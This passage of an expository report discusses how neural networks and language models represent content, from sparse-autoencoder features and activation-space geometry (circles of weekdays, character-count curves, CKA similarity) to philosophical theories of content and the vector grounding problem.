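The amount of latent 1 has dropped from 1.9 to 1.75, although the vector and latent 1 itself are the same. By contrast, the left half of a photograph looks the same however we cut up the right half.

We can reconcile any two ways of cutting up a digital photograph, such as into halves or strips, because the pieces consist of the same pixels. But two dictionaries of learned features share only the original numbers in the vector, which researchers were trying to replace.

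Latents are therefore closer to the parts that Kozak proposed for images, which are whatever a viewer needs to recognise the subject. But it is hard to decide who counts as the viewer of a latent. If it is the researcher, a latent only has to be easy to explain, and some latents in random networks are. If it is the rest of the network, the latent has to affect later processing in an appropriate way.

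### Whether there has to be one right division

Bricken and colleagues suggested that feature splitting might be harmless. Their smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the next had many more. They conjectured that a small dictionary summarises an ideal list of very specific features, many of them closely related. But they noticed that latents merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so small dictionaries are not always simple summaries of large ones.

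Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the demand for a single correct list of features. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the true level, and the best choice depends on what they want to explain. Similarly, one way of dividing a network might be best for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if we assume that a network has one natural division.

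This is a good reply to the finding that larger dictionaries contain finer latents, since a latent for scientists and a latent for Einstein can both be useful. It works less well for the finding that autoencoders with different starting weights learn different latents. Organs consist of cells, so the two levels fit together, but an unmatched latent in one autoencoder need not be a part or a combination of latents in the other. Williams and colleagues also allow for descriptions that cut across each other if they serve different purposes, but two autoencoders that differ only in their starting weights serve the same purpose. If their latents support different explanations of the same output, we need a further reason to believe either explanation.

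Williams and colleagues also point out that researchers use "feature" both for a direction inside a network and for the property it stands for, such as being the Golden Gate Bridge. In this report's terms, the direction is a vehicle and the property is a content. Two networks or two autoencoders could represent the same contents with different vehicles, so low overlap between directions shows that the proposed vehicles differ, but not that the proposed contents do. The unmatched latents that respond to unrelated things suggest that the proposed contents often differ too.

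Some researchers have tried to make the division less arbitrary. In 2025, Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed a version of the sparse autoencoder designed to produce stable dictionaries for image models. McCoy and colleagues chose the words and roles for their formula in advance instead of searching for a dictionary. This tests one proposed division more directly, but researchers have to guess the parts first, which is easier for lists and grammar than for most of what a language model does.

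Other recent work, including that of Arora and colleagues, returns to neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states its conclusion in its title, where "key-value memories" means the units in a language model's MLP layers. One advantage of neurons over latents is that they come with the network and do not change when a researcher retrains an autoencoder. But the list of neurons is unique only because the network's design fixes it, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is no more atomic than the latent for Einstein.

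## Content carried by distances and shapes in activation space

Researchers can interpret a network by listing what each neuron or latent represents on its own. But the distance between two activation vectors does not depend on how researchers divide the vectors into parts. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers think much of a network's content lies in such relations, including the shapes that many vectors form together.

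### Meaning as a position in space

The philosopher Paul Churchland, who wrote a reply to Searle's Chinese room with Patricia Churchland, also had a theory of what activation vectors mean. His role as connectionism's ambassador to philosophy began with a 1986 paper, according to Laakso, Cottrell and Keeley (2012) in *Churchland on Connectionism*. He held that a network's possible activation vectors form a space with one axis for each unit. Each concept occupies a region of this space, and concepts with similar meanings occupy regions that are close together. He illustrated this with a drawing of a three-axis space of faces, in which similar faces lie near one another, but he thought people's own space for faces probably has at least twenty axes.

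Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list several findings that the theory would explain. For example, people largely agree about which things are similar, and they identify pairs of words faster if the words have related meanings. Another finding comes from NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. When researchers grouped its hidden activation vectors by distance, the vectors for hard "c" and "k" clustered together, and the broadest division was between vowels and consonants.

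In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore named this theory "state-space semantics" and raised an objection. If concepts get their meanings from positions in a space, two people can share a concept only if they have the same space, with axes that have the same meanings. But the theory was supposed to explain what sameness of meaning is. Networks seem to make the problem worse, since they can differ in number of units as well as in weights. Fodor and Lepore also thought the theory implied holism about meaning, so that what you mean by "dog" depends on what you mean by "lightbulb". They considered this intolerable, because people with different beliefs could then never communicate.

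### Comparing distances instead of axes

Laakso and Cottrell accept that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to other representations, but they argue that we can compare the distances between patterns without matching the axes. Suppose a second network represents the four animals from the earlier example with three units instead of two.

| Animal | First network | Second network |
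|---|---|---|
| Elephant | (1, 2) | (3, −1, 5) |
| Horse | (2, 1) | (3, 1, 5) |
| Dog | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 5) |
| Mouse | (0, 1) | (1, −1, 5) |

No unit in the second network behaves like a unit in the first, but all six distances between patterns are larger in the second network by the same factor, √2. For example, the distance from elephants to horses is 1.41 in the first network and 2 in the second, and the distance from elephants to dogs is 2 in the first and 2.83 in the second. The two lists of distances therefore have a correlation of 1. Shifting, rotating or mirroring all the patterns together would not change the distances, and the correlation does not depend on their overall scale.

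Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different networks received the samples in different codes, which they compared to the senses of different species. One code gave the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths as decimals. Another gave the same intensities in binary, using 96 input units. A third numbered the samples from 001 to 627 and used three input units, one for each digit.

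Each network had three hidden units. Across networks that used the same code but had different starting weights, the distances between hidden patterns correlated above 0.87. Across networks that used different codes for intensity, they correlated above 0.8. The correlations were somewhat lower between these networks and the ones that received numbered samples. The researchers had listed the samples by colour, so the numbers were not arbitrary.

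In a second experiment, the networks had between 3 and 10 hidden units. The average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.93 for each code. The correlation between hidden distances and input distances was only 0.23 for intensities and 0.33 for numbered samples, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs. But the correlation between networks that received intensities and networks that received numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was probably because they trained the networks for less time.

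The experiments show that the distances between samples can be similar in different networks even when the networks' units don't match. But all the networks learned the same five labels, and a network that sorts samples correctly will tend to put samples with the same label close together. This alone could produce a fairly high correlation, so the result is little evidence about concepts that two people learned in different ways.

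### Neural axes and semantic axes

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that the method solves a different problem from theirs. They had asked about semantic axes, such as the width of a nose, but each axis in the experiments is the activation of one unit. Two brains might be in similar physical states without having similar thoughts, so Churchland needs an argument that the two kinds of similarity coincide.

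In one example, two people give rocks the same position on axes for hardness, colour and weight, but one of them also has an axis for how animate things are, and thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. It seems wrong to say that these people have similar concepts of a rock. In another example, a pattern of neural activity makes an animal flee. If the same neurons were put into a larger brain, with the same connections to one another, the pattern might have a different function or none.

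The rock example is less of a problem for Laakso and Cottrell than for Churchland's idea of fitting a small space inside a larger one. Their method uses distances in the full space, so it would detect that the second person places rocks closer to animals. The example of the fleeing animal is more difficult, since distances between patterns do not show how the rest of the system uses those patterns.

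Fodor and Lepore also doubt, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did, that similar meanings could replace identical ones. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only in a coma. Any two things are similar in some respect, so a theory has to specify which respects count. The animal network has the same problem. Elephants are as far from mice as from horses, but the unit for "large" receives the same sum for elephants and horses and a much lower one for mice. The raw distances are therefore a poor guide to which differences affect that unit.

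### Seven days on a circle

Distances are more informative when the patterns form a shape that suits their subject. Monday is as close to Sunday as it is to Tuesday, but if a network placed the days along a straight line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. A circle avoids this. Let k run from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place each day at an angle of 2πk/7. Two units can then store its coordinates:

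u₁ = cos(2πk/7) and u₂ = sin(2πk/7).

| Day | Angle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Unit 1 has the same activity for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday, so by itself it can identify only Monday. Unit 2 has a different value for every day, but it puts the days out of order, with Thursday between Monday and Tuesday. It would also become ambiguous if the network had to represent times of day, because almost every height on a circle belongs to two points. Together, the two units identify every point on the circle.

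Adding days is a rotation. To move j days ahead, the network turns the pattern by θ = 2πj/7:

new u₁ = u₁ cos θ − u₂ sin θ

new u₂ = u₁ sin θ + u₂ cos θ.

Adding three days to Saturday makes θ 154° and moves (−0.22, −0.97) to (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday. The network needs no extra rule for starting a new week. If the number of days to add is fixed, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, which a single layer can compute. If the number of days is part of the question, the network also has to multiply activities together, which is harder.

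In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found circles of this kind in language models. They grouped similar latents from sparse autoencoders and looked at the parts of the activation vectors that each group reconstructs. In one group's reconstructions, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and in another's, the months do. The researchers call such features irreducible because their coordinates constrain each other. The two coordinates of a day always satisfy u₁² + u₂² = 1, whereas we can describe an object's colour without mentioning its size.

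They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Partway through the computation, they replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's. The models' answers moved towards the correct day for the new starting point, and this small change had much of the effect of replacing a layer's whole activation vector. In Mistral 7B, they also tried points on the circle that do not belong to any day, and the answer still varied with the angle in roughly the expected way.

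These interventions are good evidence that the models use positions on the circle. They do not show that the models add days by rotation, because a network could identify the starting day from the circle and then compute the answer another way.

### Counting characters along a curve

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, a case in which researchers worked out more of the computation. The model has to track how many characters are already in the line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and decide whether the next word will fit. It receives the text as tokens, with no explicit information about their lengths.

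The activation vectors for successive character counts lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. The word "manifold" in the paper's title is the mathematical term for a smooth curve or surface. A sparse autoencoder divides the curve among many latents, each active for a range of counts, rather like the units in the ten-position coarse code. A researcher who looked only at the separate latents might not notice that they all track one quantity.

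If the model stored the character count as a number along one straight direction, it would have trouble comparing the count with the line's width, because attention compares vectors by taking dot products. With a single number for each quantity, the product after 36 characters of a 40-character line would be 36 × 40 = 1,440. It would also be 1,440 after 18 characters of an 80-character line, although the first line is nearly full and the second is mostly empty.

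Suppose the numbers from 0 to 80 are evenly spaced around half a circle with a radius of 1, so that neighbouring numbers are 2.25° apart. The dot product of two positions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is cos 9°, or 0.99, for the nearly full line and cos 139.5°, or −0.76, for the other.

Claude's curve is more complicated than half a circle, but the model uses it in a similar way. Each layer contains several attention heads, which compare tokens using their own weights. Some heads rotate the curve for the character count so that a count slightly below the line width lines up with the point for that width, which makes the dot product of the two highest near the end of a line. Later, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word along roughly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum of the two can show whether the word fits.

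The researchers tested this account by changing the relevant vectors and measuring how the predicted line breaks changed. They also found strings of characters that disrupted the model's tracking of position, an effect they compare to visual illusions. The evidence is unusually detailed, but the task was favourable because character counts have an obvious order, so the researchers knew roughly what kind of shape to look for. It is much less clear what shape to expect for concepts such as irony or justice.

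### Measuring how alike two networks are

Researchers now use methods related to Laakso and Cottrell's to compare networks with one another and with brains. In representational similarity analysis, they give two systems the same inputs, tabulate how much each system's responses differ for every pair of inputs, and measure how well the two tables agree. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, write that such a table "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons". Researchers can therefore compare whole patterns of activity without interpreting the individual units.

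Another measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), has become the de facto standard in machine learning, according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*. It uses dot products instead of distances. Researchers first subtract a network's average activation vector from each of its vectors. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the first network's vectors for inputs i and j, and let Lᵢⱼ be the same for the second network. The score is

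CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum covers all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. The score is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other, as it is for the two animal networks.

Two networks can get a high similarity score even if they respond to different features of the images. If a set of photographs shows cows in fields and cars on roads, a network that responded only to the animals and vehicles would separate the photographs the same way as one that responded only to the grass and tarmac. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that contradictory findings about brains and networks could arise because researchers draw the wrong conclusions about mechanisms from similarity scores.

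### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) based a much more ambitious claim on alignment scores. They found that alignment between models increases as the models become larger and more capable, across different designs and even when one model processes images and the other text. Researchers can compare an image model with a text model by giving one photographs and the other the captions. Huh and colleagues suggest that models converge because a single reality lies behind all their data, and any sufficiently capable model will learn to approximate it.

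Gröger and colleagues (2026) questioned the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A larger model offers more opportunities for accidental alignment, so scores can rise with size even if the models have learned nothing in common. We can see this from the formula for CKA. If two networks with p units each respond to n inputs with unrelated random numbers, their score will be about

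p / (p + n).

With 100 inputs, two networks of 10 units score about 0.09, while two networks of 1,000 units score about 0.91. The larger networks score higher because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both tables have large numbers where an input is paired with itself and relatively small ones elsewhere. A researcher can estimate how much of a score is accidental by shuffling which input goes with which vector in one network and recalculating the score.

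Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report that many of the alignment effects disappeared after Gröger and colleagues' correction. Some more local forms of agreement survived, such as which inputs are close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim "Aristotelian". The result is still interesting, because there was no obvious reason to expect a model trained on pictures and one trained on text to agree even about neighbours. But it is far from showing that the models share one overall map of reality.

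Landau and Keren also raise an objection that would apply even if the alignment were perfect. Alignment shows that two models organise their inputs in similar ways, but it does not determine what their states represent. It cannot explain, for instance, why a state caused by both dogs and badly lit horses should represent dogs. Landau and Keren are willing to accept that models may converge on a shared statistical model of their data. They object to the further inference that the models therefore represent the world itself, which Huh and colleagues encourage by comparing their idea to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world.

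In the animal network, the distances between patterns don't determine which animal each pattern stands for. The four patterns are the corners of a square. If we turned the square by 90°, every pattern would stand for a different animal, but the set of distances would be the same. Researchers avoid this ambiguity by labelling each pattern with the input that caused it. They can use distances to show that two networks represent elephants similarly, but they need the labels to know that the similarity concerns elephants.

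### Attention and the use of distances

A researcher can measure distances in any network, whether or not the network uses them. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation exploits it. Attention provides such an operation. For a token with the running vector x and an earlier token with the running vector y, an attention head computes

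score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y),

where W_Q and W_K are tables of weights that the head learned in training. A higher score gives the earlier token more influence on the later one. For vectors of length 1, a dot product contains the same information as a distance, since

distance² = 2 − 2 × dot product.

On the circle of days, for example, Monday and Tuesday have a dot product of 0.62 and a squared distance of 0.75. The weights also partly answer Fodor and Lepore's point that things are always similar in some respect, because each head's own weights determine the respects in which it compares tokens.

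Mallory contrasts attention with recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, compress it into a single hidden vector, and have no built-in operation for relating one word's vector to another's. This contrast may be a little too sharp, because ordinary units can learn to approximate multiplication, and a recurrent network could use them to compare its hidden vector with the next word's vector. But attention directly compares any two tokens in its context.

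Mallory concludes that we should not expect language models to have just one kind of vehicle or one format. Some contents lie in directions, and others in the distances that attention uses. Some representations are purely nominal, with no meaningful relation between form and content, such as the tokens that some tokenization methods produce. Others are analogue, because the vehicles as a group mirror some structure in the world. In structural representations, the relations between vehicles also represent relations between the things they stand for. Contents stored in a network's weights may also differ in kind from those in its activation vectors.

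Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, thinks these models have a more limited range of formats. He argues that human language depends on formats more complex than linear ones, and that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can support only linear formats or simpler ones. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* explains that, on his view, a model with simple internal formats can still represent complex structures in the world. So a language model might combine several formats, as Mallory believes, even if each one is simple.

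### One kind of representation or two

Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that analogue and structural representation are the same kind of representation. A thermometer seems simpler than a map only because it has fewer dimensions. The height of its liquid varies with temperature over time, whereas the grey levels of a photograph vary with the light from place to place. Thermometers spread over a region would form a heat map, and photographs taken one after another form a video. All of these preserve the order of some magnitude.

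The mapping does not have to be one-to-one. A thermometer that moves in steps of one degree represents many slightly different temperatures with the same height. Mallory used to require something closer to a one-to-one match but now accepts this correction. Maley still requires the order to be natural, such as from shorter to taller. Suppose that heights of 12 cm, 44 cm and 5 cm stood for 0 °C, 1 °C and 2 °C. We could always invent a relation that put the heights in that order and say the mapping preserved it, so preserving an invented order means very little.

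Maley distinguishes how a system uses a representation from what kind of representation it is. He compares a simple wind gauge with the Norden bombsight, a mechanical computer for aiming bombs. The gauge only counts its own rotations, while the bombsight uses the wind speed in a calculation that involves several thousand moving parts. Maley classifies both as analogue because both represent wind speed by a magnitude.

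Mallory replies that a medium can vary in more ways than a system is sensitive to, and that adding dimensions does not create operations that use them. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also distinguishes a well-organised set of representations from structural representation. Some neurons represent the number of items present by their firing rate, with similar rates representing similar numbers. This organisation can help the brain add numbers, even if the difference between two rates does not represent anything.

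The circle of days does not obviously fit Maley's account, because he requires magnitudes that run from less to more, and Sunday comes both before and after Monday. However, he counts clock hands as analogue, and they also move in a circle. We can also treat the gap between two days as the magnitude. The patterns for days one, two and three steps apart on the circle are 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 apart, so larger gaps between days correspond to larger distances between patterns.

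On Maley's view, both the circle of days and the curve of character counts are structural. On Mallory's view, the character counts qualify because attention heads compare them with the line's width, but the days qualify only if the model uses the relations between them, for instance by rotating the circle. Mallory's distinction seems more useful for studying networks, because researchers can find a shape in activation space much more easily than they can show that a network uses it.

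On either view, the vector for Tuesday is not an icon of the week, because only all seven vectors together form the circle. But when a language model processes a sentence about Tuesday and Friday, it has vectors for both days at once, and attention can compare them.

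## What makes a pattern about one thing and not another

The distances between dogs, wolves and lorries can be similar in two networks, but these distances do not show which pattern stands for dogs. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, asks what determines the content of a mental representation, and calls this the content question. There is no agreed answer. One would help psychologists, who disagree, for example, about whether infants represent other people's beliefs or merely keep track of their behaviour.

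### A pattern for dogs, wolves and grass

Suppose an image classifier has learned to name animals and objects from photographs that people labelled. One pattern of activity across 50 of its hidden units occurs mostly when a photograph shows a dog. We show the classifier 1,000 new photographs and count how often the pattern occurs.

| Photograph | Number | Pattern occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 200 | 190 |
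| Dog elsewhere | 100 | 80 |
| Wolf on grass | 20 | 16 |
| Wolf elsewhere | 30 | 4 |
| Something else on grass | 150 | 10 |
| Something else elsewhere | 500 | 0 |

The pattern occurs for 300 photographs, and 270 of them show dogs. If we say that the pattern represents dogs and is wrong the other 30 times, we need a reason to call those 30 cases mistakes.

### Causes and correlations

On the simplest causal theory, the pattern represents whatever causes it. Informational theories use correlation instead, so the pattern represents what it indicates, as smoke indicates fire. When the pattern occurs, the chance that the photograph shows a dog rises from 30% to 90%. But the chance that it shows grass also rises, from 37% to 72%, and the chance that it shows a dog or a wolf rises from 35% to 97%.

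On the simplest theory, a pattern is about whatever causes it. If wolves as well as dogs cause a pattern, its content could be "dog or wolf", and the pattern would then be correct when a wolf caused it. On this theory, a pattern could never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

Looking for the closest correlation does not help determine what a pattern is about. The table below shows how often each candidate content agrees with the pattern, meaning both are present or both are absent.

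| Candidate content | Agreement with the pattern |
|---|---|
| Grass | 76.2% |
| Dog or wolf | 93.0% |
| Dog | 94.0% |
| Dog, or wolf on grass | 95.2% |

The strangest candidate fits best because it turns most of the wolf errors into correct answers. We could keep adding exceptions until agreement reached 100%.

Landau and Keren point out that there are also many steps between a dog and the state it causes, such as the pattern of light the dog reflects. In a classifier, one of these steps is the array of pixels. The pixels completely determine whether the state occurs, so the state correlates perfectly with a certain set of pixel arrays and only imperfectly with dogs.

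Fodor's own solution was that errors depend on correct cases. Wolves cause the pattern only because dogs do, but dogs would still cause it if wolves did not. This asymmetry is hard to find in our classifier. We could probably retrain it so that only dogs produced the pattern, or so that only wolves did. Both animals may produce the pattern because of their fur and ears, in which case neither link depends on the other.

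These informational theories all allow a meaningful whole to be made of units that mean nothing, because units can carry information jointly. In the earlier code, for example, only a comparison of two units reveals a face. But such wholes would be rare, because almost every unit in a working network correlates with something.

According to Wu (2026, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*), the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build representation out of information by adding a learning period. During training, the pattern would acquire the function of indicating dogs, so if a wolf produced it afterwards, that would be an error. This suits classifiers well, because their training usually has a definite end. But we still have to explain why training gives the pattern that function and not another.

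### What training selected

Teleosemantic theories base content on function and usually base function on history. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses the example of the heart, whose function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped past animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts still exist. Similarly, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When an optical illusion makes these cells respond to an edge that isn't there, they misrepresent the scene.

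Our classifier's training rewarded the pattern when it led to the answer "dog" for a dog and penalised it when it led to that answer for a wolf. On a teleosemantic theory, the pattern therefore represents dogs, and its response to wolves is an error. Although grass was a clue that helped the classifier find dogs, it is not part of the content, because the presence of a dog made the answer "dog" correct.

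A pattern's content can then differ from its most frequent cause. Suppose we had trained the classifier to warn farmers about wolves, with a heavy penalty for missing one. A pattern might still represent wolves even if dogs caused it ten times as often as wolves did. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about animals that must detect predators, for which many false alarms may be better than one fatal miss.

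Training does not always determine what a pattern is about. If every dog in the training photographs stood on grass, and nothing else in them did, the contents "dog", "grass" and "dog on grass" would explain the classifier's success equally well. If we chose "dog" because the people who wrote the labels meant dogs, the content would depend partly on what those people had in mind, and not only on how the classifier came to work.

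Teleosemantics does not require single units to have content either. A heart's function is to pump blood, though each of its muscle cells has only the function of contracting. Training adjusts each unit's weights, but it may keep a unit only for what it adds to the whole pattern. That unit would have a function, but not the function of indicating anything. Another unit might have content of its own if training kept it because it responded to fur.

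### The classifier from the swamp

The best-known objection to these theories is a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical copy of him. As *What really lives in the swamp?* explains, this Swampman would give thoughtful answers to questions, so he seems to have representations, but he has no history of selection.

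Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case for language models. In our example, suppose someone gives a new classifier random weights, and by chance they match the trained classifier's. The two would respond identically to all 1,000 photographs. If content depends on history, the pattern represents dogs in the trained classifier but nothing in the new one.

The philosopher Rosa Cao notes that historical theories also don't fit well with scientific practice. Neuroscientists posit representations to explain how a brain works now, and they can often do so without knowing how the relevant cells evolved.

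Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content when he first appears. According to Landau and Keren, Shea thinks Swampman's states could acquire content once he interacted with his surroundings and learned from feedback. The relevant functions can come from learning or design as well as evolution, so it does not matter that networks did not evolve. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree, and think that even brief further training would start to give functions to the accidental network.

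This answer has the odd consequence that a little further training might take the pattern from representing nothing to representing dogs, while leaving the weights almost unchanged. Shea can reply that we had no basis for calling any of the accidental classifier's answers right or wrong until something depended on them. This is easier to accept about a classifier than about Swampman, who seems to be thinking.

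Ordinary copies of a network do not raise the problem. If an engineer copies the trained classifier to another computer, the copy has its weights because of the original's training, so it can inherit the original's functions.

### Matching structures

Williams and colleagues describe another family of theories, in which content depends on structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among vehicles match relations among the things they represent. Its defenders include the philosophers Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. Daniel Williams and Lincoln Colling call representations based on structural correspondence iconic. They argue that neuroscience has been moving towards this view and away from the idea that the brain uses arbitrary symbols.

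Williams and Colling's main argument is that whatever makes a state a representation should also help to explain what the state does. We could interpret the parts of a bird's navigation system as a conversation between Churchill and Hitler, but that interpretation wouldn't help to explain how the bird gets home. In contrast, a rat can find its way through a maze because relations among cells in its brain match relations among places.

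In our classifier, the dog pattern might lie close to the wolf pattern, further from the cat pattern and very far from the lorry pattern. If these distances match how similar the things look, the dog pattern represents dogs because it has the same place among the patterns as dogs have among the things. A wolf that produces the dog pattern ends up in the wrong place, like a town drawn on the wrong side of a river on a map. Williams and Colling add that maps are better or worse rather than true or false, so this kind of accuracy comes in degrees.

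The mathematician Max Newman raised a serious problem for this approach in 1928, when he criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection of things has any structure we like, provided it has enough members. We can pair the patterns for dogs, wolves, cats and lorries with Peru, a teapot, Tuesday and the number nine, and define how "near" these things are to each other by how close their patterns are. Peru is then nearer to the teapot than to the number nine, because the dog pattern is closer to the wolf pattern than to the lorry pattern, and the two structures match. If a structural theory requires only that some such mapping exists, meeting that requirement shows only that the world contains at least four things.

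One reply is to count only natural relations, as Maley does for analogue representation. This rules out Peru and the teapot, but not other subjects with a similar structure. For example, the animal network described earlier could also sort drinks.

A better reply is that the system has to exploit the relations. Williams and Colling note that a map of London resembles countless other things, but a traveller who uses it to reach King's Cross relies only on its resemblance to London. When a photograph is blurred, our classifier might rely on the distance between dogs and wolves. The resulting pattern would fall between the two, and the classifier would split its confidence between "dog" and "wolf" and give almost none to "lorry". This works because dogs look like wolves, not because of the invented relation between Peru and the teapot.

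The reply answers Newman's objection, but it requires an account of success, because exploiting a relation means using it to succeed at something. If success depends on what training selected, structural theories need some of the same history as teleosemantics.

Individual units don't need content here, because the relations hold between whole patterns. A pattern gets its content from its place among other patterns, so it would have none by itself. Parts of a pattern would have content if the layer kept the layout of the photograph and later layers used that layout. One group of units might then represent the dog's head and another its tail, as the Parts Principle requires.

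### Roles inside the network

According to functional role theories, a state gets its content from what it does in the system, including what produces it and how it affects other states. For example, people who understand the word "and" infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and infer each of these from the combined sentence. The meaning of "and" may consist entirely of such inferences.

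In the classifier, the dog pattern makes the answer "dog" more likely and "cat" less likely, whether a dog or a wolf produced it. Calling the wolf case an error assumes that these effects are right for a dog, rather than for a dog or wolf. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that relations between representations can account for logical words, but not for words about things in the world. If we add links between representations and the world, the disjunction problem returns.

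These theories also face the charge of holism that Fodor and Lepore brought against Churchland. Suppose our 50 units connect directly to ten possible answers through 500 weights. An engineer adds an eleventh answer, for tractors, and retrains the classifier. This adds 50 weights and slightly changes many of the others. If every effect of a pattern contributes to its content, the dog pattern now has a different meaning, and patterns in two separately trained classifiers almost never have the same content.

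Someone could reply that only some effects matter, but they would then have to say which ones without assuming that the pattern is about dogs. They could instead accept that the content has changed a little. This seems harmless for a classifier that still recognises dogs, although Fodor would object that a similar meaning is not the same meaning.

A whole pattern can play the role of a concept even if no unit in it does. But each unit also affects later layers, and if any effect were enough for content, the units would have content too. A functional role theory therefore supports the claim that units are meaningless only if it requires content to involve more than having some effect. For the concept of a dog, it might require supporting the inferences we associate with dogs.

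### A dictionary without pictures

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who later ran the experiments on line lengths, posed the symbol grounding problem by asking how meaningless symbols can be "grounded in anything but other meaningless symbols" (quoted in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, 2021). Developing Searle's Chinese room argument, he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more unfamiliar characters.

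Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. Iconic representations would preserve the shapes that objects project onto a sensory surface, such as the retina. Categorical representations would keep only the features that help sort objects into kinds. Other symbols could then get their meanings from combinations of these grounded symbols. A person who had learned "horse" and "stripes" through the senses could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

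Our classifier has something like both kinds of sensory representation. The pixel array is an icon, and the dog pattern picks out features common to many dogs. Each part of the icon represents something simple, such as the colour at one place, but the individual units in the dog pattern need not represent anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Harnad has connected symbols only to other representations, which leaves open what makes the sensory representations about the world. If they represent things by resembling them, then the resemblance grounds them, not their origin in the senses. For example, tracing the classifier's dog pattern back to the pixels does not tell us whether it represents dogs, or dogs and some wolves.

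### Language models and the vector grounding problem

A language model trained only on text receives no pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how its vectors could refer to anything in the world, apart from the meanings that people read into them. They call this the vector grounding problem. The vectors are lists of numbers that a network transforms by algebra, unlike the symbols in Harnad's problem, which a program manipulates by their shapes.

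In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus test, two people on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. The octopus has never knowingly encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

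Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's states can refer to the world if they carry information about things in it and were selected because they carry that information. The first condition is easy to meet, since people wrote the text the model is trained on, and their experience of the world shaped what they wrote. This link to the world is indirect, but people also refer to things they have no direct contact with. Most can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

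Someone who sides with Harnad could answer that people can learn about uranium from descriptions only because they learned many other words through their senses. In a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models differ substantially from people because they depend completely on people's contact with the world.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's basic training rewards it only for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument relies on later training, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer accurate answers, this training favours internal states that keep track of the facts. Such states can have content even if the model sometimes gets the facts wrong, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

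They argue more cautiously that predicting text may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from written game records. It developed directions that encode the state of the board, and changing those directions changed its predictions to match. They expect this mainly in limited domains, because ordinary conversation has few rules as strict as those of a game.

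Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a comparatively minor stage of training determined whether there is meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content doesn't depend on being impressive. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without any.

A more worrying objection is that judges can reward only what they believe to be accurate, so training may select states that track the judges' beliefs rather than the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, refers to the world, because its training rewards only correct matches. But people usually write captions to describe what a photograph shows, just as judges try to choose true answers. If the judges' aims can connect a language model to the world, it is unclear why the caption writers' aims cannot do the same for CLIP,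 or our labels for the dog classifier.

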